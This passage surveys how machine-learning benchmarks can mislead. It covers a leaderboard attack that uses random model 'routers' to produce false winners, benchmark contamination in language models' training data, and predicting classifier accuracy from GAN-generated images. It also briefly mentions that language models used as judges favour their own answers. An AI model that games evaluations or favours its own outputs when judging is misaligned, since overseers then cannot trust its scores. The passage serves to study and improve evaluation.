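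Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four real language-model benchmarks, using a version of the coin-flipping recipe. The attacker takes two language models with different strengths and builds thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. The attacker keeps the routers that do well according to the feedback and, for each question, uses the model that most of them chose. They call the resulting system a false winner if it ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

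When the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials on average. When it released the task-by-task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, the average rose to 95%. The contrast was greatest on HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks, where the rates were 1% and 99%. On LiveBench they were 76% and 88%, so releasing only the overall score does not always give much protection against the attack. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

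A leaderboard can reduce the damage by requiring a minimum improvement over the previous best score. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, requiring each improvement to exceed half a point cut the false-winner rate from 93% to 67% with task-by-task feedback, and from 56% to 8% with a single score. But larger margins eventually hide real progress too. These results all concern a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

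Their result undermines the Ladder explanation more than the razor, because the razor's bound does not depend on how much feedback the developer received. The description would have to include which random routers took part in the vote, as with the coin-flipping recipe.

### When the training data contains the answers

The referee would also have to rebuild the language models themselves, and their training data pose a problem for the razor. Arora and Zhang's descriptions can leave out the training data because ImageNet's training images are public, fixed and the same for everyone. Each language model developer instead collects different text from the web, often years after a benchmark's release, and that text may include the benchmark's questions and answers.

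If the referee's text collection contains the test answers, the referee is no longer independent of the test set, and the union bound fails. The short instruction "train on this text" could then produce a model that has memorized every answer, with a perfect test score and a tiny description length. The proof would hold again only if the description included everything in the training data that depends on the test set, which outsiders rarely have the data to identify.

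One way to look for contamination is to compare models' results on old and new questions. *MathArena* (2025) did this with the AIME, an annual mathematics competition for American school students, and found that many models did better on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10% to 20%. This gap points to contamination because the 2024 exam had been online for longer. The comparison is imperfect, since the exam's difficulty varies from year to year, each year has only 30 questions, and eight of the 2025 problems were already online in a similar form.

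*LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their training data ended. The largest drop was only 4%, and outdated medical knowledge could explain part of it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence from four public base models, which are language models that have had only their initial training on text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test set, sometimes in their original order and in one case with the original typo. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. The study counted a match only if the question and answer were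 complete and nearly verbatim.

The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every example it had reproduced as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost 1.5 and 1.3. The penalty is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But a model can also benefit from test questions that it never reproduces, so a small loss does not prove that its training data was free of test questions.

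Developers have begun to retire benchmarks because of contamination. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of programming ability. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement.

### What still works, according to Hardt

Moritz Hardt, who designed the Ladder with Blum, has since written *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), a book on why benchmarks work. The book lists the usual complaints, including gaming, overfitting and results that do not transfer to the real world. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these complaints but argues that model rankings have proved reliable. Accuracies change from one dataset to the next, even between similar datasets, but the order of the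 models mostly stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt thinks that training on web data threatens even the rankings of models, because a worse model may score higher if it has trained more on the test task. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This partly restores the shared training set that the razor relies on, without retraining any model from scratch. It evens out practice at a kind of task, but a model that has memorized the test answers would presumably keep its advantage.

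Hardt describes two further problems that have no such remedy. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse, so that adding weak models can reorder the leaders. And as models become better than the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a small number of human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

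## Predicting test accuracy with images from a GAN

The razor starts from a test score and bounds how much it can overstate a classifier's accuracy on unseen data. In a separate project, *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), Zhang, Arushi Gupta, Nikunj Saunshi and Arora asked whether they could predict that accuracy without a test set, from only the classifier and its training data.

Anyone with spare labelled examples can simply measure that accuracy. Theorists want to predict it because a good predictor might show which properties of a network make it generalize. The classical answer is a bound of the form

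$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{|S|}} + \text{a small term}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of training examples and C is a complexity measure, such as the number of parameters or the overall size of the weights. For deep networks, these bounds are usually vacuous, as the razor's would be if it counted a bit for every parameter. A complexity bound has to cover every network of the same complexity, including those that memorize the training images and fail on everything else, and training usually finds much better ones. Zhang and colleagues add that such measures may not even correlate well with how networks actually generalize.

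In 2020, the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition invited researchers to look for better predictors by experiment. According to Mouton's 2024 doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, the organisers supplied 550 trained networks in eight tasks. All scored about 99% or higher on their training data, so contestants could not tell them apart by training accuracy. Contestants had to rank the networks in each task by generalization gap, using only the networks and their training data.

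The leading entries tested networks on altered training images. The winners averaged pairs of images from the same class, then measured accuracy on the blends and how tightly each class clustered inside the network. The runners-up used flips, crops and colour changes. Zhang and colleagues instead generated entirely new images.

### The method

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator also receives a label, such as "frog", so each image it produces is already labelled.

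The method trains a class-conditional GAN on the classifier's own training set. It then draws N labelled images, with the same mix of classes as the training set, and reports the fraction that the classifier f gets right. This synthetic accuracy is the prediction:

$$\hat g(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(\tilde x_i) = \tilde y_i\bigr]$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is a generated image, $\tilde y_i$ is its label, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least as many synthetic images as training images. With 50,000 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error from the random draw is only 0.13 percentage points.

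None of these steps uses a test image. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues downloaded a GAN from a public library called StudioGAN instead of training their own. They mainly used BigGAN, a well-known image generator, trained with a technique called DiffAug.

### How well it predicted

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on classifiers from six architecture families, trained with various learning rates and other settings. They used one GAN per dataset and compared synthetic accuracy directly with test accuracy, without fitting a line. An R² of 1 would therefore mean that every prediction was exactly right, and an R² of 0 that the predictions were no better than guessing the average test accuracy each time. R² was 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Judging by the rank correlations, synthetic accuracy ordered about 93% of pairs of classifiers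 correctly on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on Tiny ImageNet.

For the PGDL tasks, they used the difference between training accuracy and synthetic accuracy to predict the generalization gap. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) defines the competition's score as the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a prediction adds to what settings such as learning rate and depth already show about which networks generalize better. A score of 0 means that the prediction adds nothing, and 100 means that it removes all remaining uncertainty.

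| Task | Best score from the top three teams | GAN method |
|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10, VGG-style networks | 52.6 | 62.6 |
| 2: SVHN (house numbers) | 48.3 | 34.7 |
| 4: CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 57.8 | 52.8 |
| 5: CINIC-10, without batch normalization | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16.2 | 30.3 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 25.9 | 33.5 |

The GAN method beat every entry from the top three teams on four of the six tasks. The middle column is a demanding comparison because it shows the best of five entries, chosen separately for each task.

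Zhang and colleagues left out tasks 6 and 7, on flowers and pets, because GAN training did not work on them without much adjustment. Their training sets have only 2,040 and 3,680 images, and the class sizes are very uneven. This gap in the evidence is awkward because researchers with so little data have the most to gain from not setting some aside for testing.

Mouton also objects that researchers who published methods after the competition ignored its split between development tasks and held-out tasks, so they may have tuned their methods to all the tasks. The danger is real, since by Mouton's figures the runners-up averaged 39.0 on the development tasks and 10.2 on the held-out ones. But it seems smaller for the GAN method, because Zhang and colleagues report that they did no hyperparameter search and used BigGAN's default CIFAR-10 settings throughout. They suspect that these defaults suit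 CIFAR-10 and similar data especially well.

In another benchmark, DEMOGEN, methods must predict the accuracy itself instead of a ranking. They may use the known test accuracies of some of the benchmark's 756 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used these to fit a line, $a\cdot\hat g(f)+b$, that predicts test accuracy from synthetic accuracy. The table gives R² for classifiers left out of the fit.

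| Classifiers | Best earlier method | GAN method |
|---|---|---|
| 216 Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.986 to 0.995 (five GANs) |
| 216 ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.869 to 0.928 (five GANs) |
| 324 ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.991 to 0.993 (two GANs) |

These scores use test data, because the line depends on known test accuracies. But the line adds little. When Zhang and colleagues used the raw synthetic accuracy as the prediction, R² was still between 0.928 and 0.995.

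### Why a limited GAN can still measure accuracy

The success surprised the researchers, because two of them had earlier found that GANs reproduce only a small part of the variety in their training data, a failure known as mode collapse. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, measured it using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator can produce M equally likely images, a sample of about $\sqrt{M}$ images will probably contain a duplicate. They drew samples, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates.

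For one popular GAN trained on celebrity faces, samples of 400 contained near-duplicates at least half the time. This suggests that the GAN can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 in the training set. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, duplicates were as frequent in samples of 500 ships or 50 cars, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars. The duplicates were not copies of training images. The test can mislead if the generator produces a few images very often and many others rarely, though Arora and Zhang would count that as a failure too.

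GAN images are also poor training data. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained a standard classifier on images from a version of BigGAN instead of ImageNet's training images. The classifier was 42.7% accurate on real images, compared with 73.1% when trained on the real set.

In a blog post, *Predicting Generalization using GANs*, the researchers explain how such a GAN could still predict test accuracy. Suppose it can produce only 10,000 distinct images, plus 1,000 minor variations of each. That makes ten million images, but a classifier trained on them would see far less variety than in ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Measuring accuracy takes much less variety. If the 10,000 images are like independent draws from the real distribution, a classifier with 90% accuracy will get a score with a standard error of

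$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. Even 2,500 distinct images, the estimate for cars, would give a standard error of 0.6 points.

Lack of variety is therefore a smaller problem than bias. The argument holds only if the distinct images are a fair sample, and a GAN that leaves out the difficult cases will make every classifier's accuracy look too high, however many images it produces. Ravuri and Vinyals found whole ImageNet classes that BigGAN failed to capture.

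The GAN must also not copy its training images. The PGDL networks label almost all of those images correctly, so a GAN that memorized them would give every network a score near 100% and be useless for ranking. The method can rank these networks, which is evidence that the GANs produce something new.

Zhang and colleagues looked for further clues in how classifiers represent the images. Just before its final layer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called features. For two sets of images, S and S′, they compared the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features using the Fréchet distance:

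$$\|\mu_S-\mu_{S'}\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left[\Sigma_S+\Sigma_{S'}-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_{S'})^{1/2}\right]$$

It is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. They calculated it separately for each class and added up the results, so synthetic images of frogs count as close only if they resemble real images of frogs.

On CIFAR-10, all 216 DEMOGEN ResNets placed the synthetic images closer to the test images than they placed the training images. The 162 with at least 97% training accuracy also placed the synthetic images closer to the test images than to the training images. This seems odd, since the GAN was trained only on the training images. The same held for the classifiers from the six mixed families, so it doesn't depend on the classifier resembling the GAN's discriminator.

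A likely explanation is that a network's own training images are unusual. The network has adjusted its weights until those images fall into neat groups, while test and synthetic images are both new to it and scatter more. This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues report the second finding only for networks that had fitted their training data closely. The distance depends on how a classifier represents the images, so it does not show that the GAN has captured the real distribution.

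### Choosing the GAN without a test set

The predictions can go wrong if the GAN's training changes what its images look like. Researchers often enlarge a training set through data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or flipped copies of its images. Half of DEMOGEN's CIFAR-100 classifiers had trained with augmentation. Zhang and colleagues trained three GANs to see how augmentation affected the predictions.

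When only the real images shown to the discriminator were augmented, synthetic accuracy was far from test accuracy for classifiers trained without augmentation. The generator had probably learned to imitate the altered images, which those classifiers had not been trained on. The problem disappeared when the GAN was trained without any augmentation. The best results came from DiffAug, which applies the same changes to real and generated images before the discriminator sees them, so the generator isn't rewarded for imitating the changes.

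Zhang and colleagues could tell which GAN to trust because they could compare the predictions with the test accuracies. Someone with no test set would have three different predictions and no obvious way to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues also do not say how StudioGAN's developers selected the GANs they released. If the developers compared candidates with test images, a little information about the test set could have entered the predictions.

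The evidence is also limited to small images, mostly 32 pixels across, and popular architectures, and Zhang and colleagues would not be surprised if the method failed on others. They know of no theory that fully explains why it works. Mouton adds that the method doesn't connect a network's accuracy to any property of the network, so it does little to answer the theorists' original question.

### Could it detect overfitting to the test set?

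The method might also help detect overfitting to a test set, although this is an inference, and Zhang and colleagues do not use it for that purpose. Suppose a team has tuned a classifier until it does well on CIFAR-10's test images partly by luck. The GAN was not trained on those images, so the luck should not raise the classifier's accuracy on synthetic images, and its test accuracy should be too high by comparison. If the gap were larger for heavily tuned classifiers than for lightly tuned ones, test-set reuse would be a plausible explanation.

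The effect would have to be larger than the GAN's own errors, which seems unlikely. When Roelofs and colleagues found noticeable inflation in a large Kaggle contest, it was about one point. The GAN's predictions of CIFAR-10 test accuracy have an R² of 0.804, which leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so the prediction for a single classifier could easily be off by a point for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

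Overfitting shared by all classifiers would be harder still to detect. If reuse had raised every test score by two points, the synthetic accuracies would all be two points below the test scores, as they could be if the GAN's images were slightly too hard. Fitting a line to known test accuracies, as on DEMOGEN, would remove the difference. Zhang and colleagues also judged their predictions by public test sets that researchers had reused for years, so a prediction that matched an inflated score would count as correct.

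Synthetic accuracy therefore cannot measure the meta-overfitting error, and unlike the razor it does not guarantee an upper bound on it. The close agreement on CIFAR-10 is mild evidence against very large overfitting, because if there were such overfitting, a GAN that never saw the test images would have had to be wrong by about the same amount for every classifier. But Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers in their mixed experiment using a small grid of settings, so these classifiers did not come from a long competition for higher test accuracy.

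### Later work on synthetic test data

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) later used synthetic test data for a different purpose, to measure accuracy for groups with few test examples, such as older Black people in a census dataset. The researchers trained a generator on the whole test set and used it to generate more examples of the small group. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those from the real examples alone. But because the generator learns from the test set, this approach doesn't avoid overfitting to it.

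They also trained several generators and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This matters because, as *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) explains, treating one synthetic dataset as real ignores uncertainty about the generator. Zhang and colleagues drew a single synthetic set from each GAN, so their predictions have no such error bars, although the agreement between five GANs on DEMOGEN is reassuring.

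Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, found that a model's raw error on synthetic data can be far from its true error. On a dataset about which bank customers open a term deposit, one model had a synthetic error of 18.4% and a true error of 9.7%. The synthetic errors also ranked the models incorrectly. Of eight models, the decision tree had the lowest true error (9.4%) but the highest synthetic error (24.3%), even though the generator had trained on the same data they used to calculate the true errors. On a census dataset, the synthetic errors were much closer to the true ones.

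They proved that the difference between a model's true error and its error on synthetic data depends on how differently it performs on real and generated examples from the same small region of the data. From this they derived a lower bound on the true error. Using 500 real labelled examples, they got a bound of 8.5% for the model with a true error of 9.7%. The razor instead gives an upper bound, which limits how bad a model can be.

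For language models, the generator writes questions instead of drawing images. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.923 between models' results on human-written questions and on questions that a language model wrote from documents. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had language models write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions were often valid, but easier for models than the human-written originals.

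Rankings based on synthetic data can also be unreliable. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic questions ranked search settings reliably, but not the language models that write the answers. They suggest this is because the synthetic tasks differed from the human ones and the style of the questions favoured certain models.

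Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) describes one trained on CIFAR-10 under differential privacy. Classifiers ranked similarly on its images and on real test images, but they had been trained on synthetic images, unlike Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on real ones. *GenSyn10* (2026) is closer to Zhang and colleagues' design because it tested classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10. They reached up to 96.86% accuracy on small images from three modern generators. This shows that the images are recognizable, but not that they would rank classifiers correctly.

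More realistic pictures do not necessarily make better tests. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained the same kind of network on images from each of 13 text-to-image models, then tested it on new images from the same model and on real photographs. The network trained on Flux-dev images scored 95.5% on synthetic images and 19.3% on real ones. The network trained on images from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best on real photographs, at 45.5%, but had one of the lowest synthetic scores, 79.6%. Classes were apparently too easy to tell apart in the newer generators' images.

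In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) instead compared classifiers trained on images from the same generator. They used four current generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, and trained 90 architectures on the synthetic images. Synthetic and real error rose and fell together, with an r² of up to 0.92. So synthetic images may be useful for comparing classifiers that share a generator, even when scores from different generators are not comparable.

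Odunlami and colleagues also showed why no general guarantee is possible. A neural network could tell the synthetic images from the real ones almost perfectly, although many looked like photographs. A classifier could therefore do well on one kind and badly on the other. They built such a classifier by training it on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with wrong labels. Its error was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. They say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. They attribute the usual agreement between synthetic and real error to the way neural networks learn, but don't explain why the agreement is so much better than the worst case.
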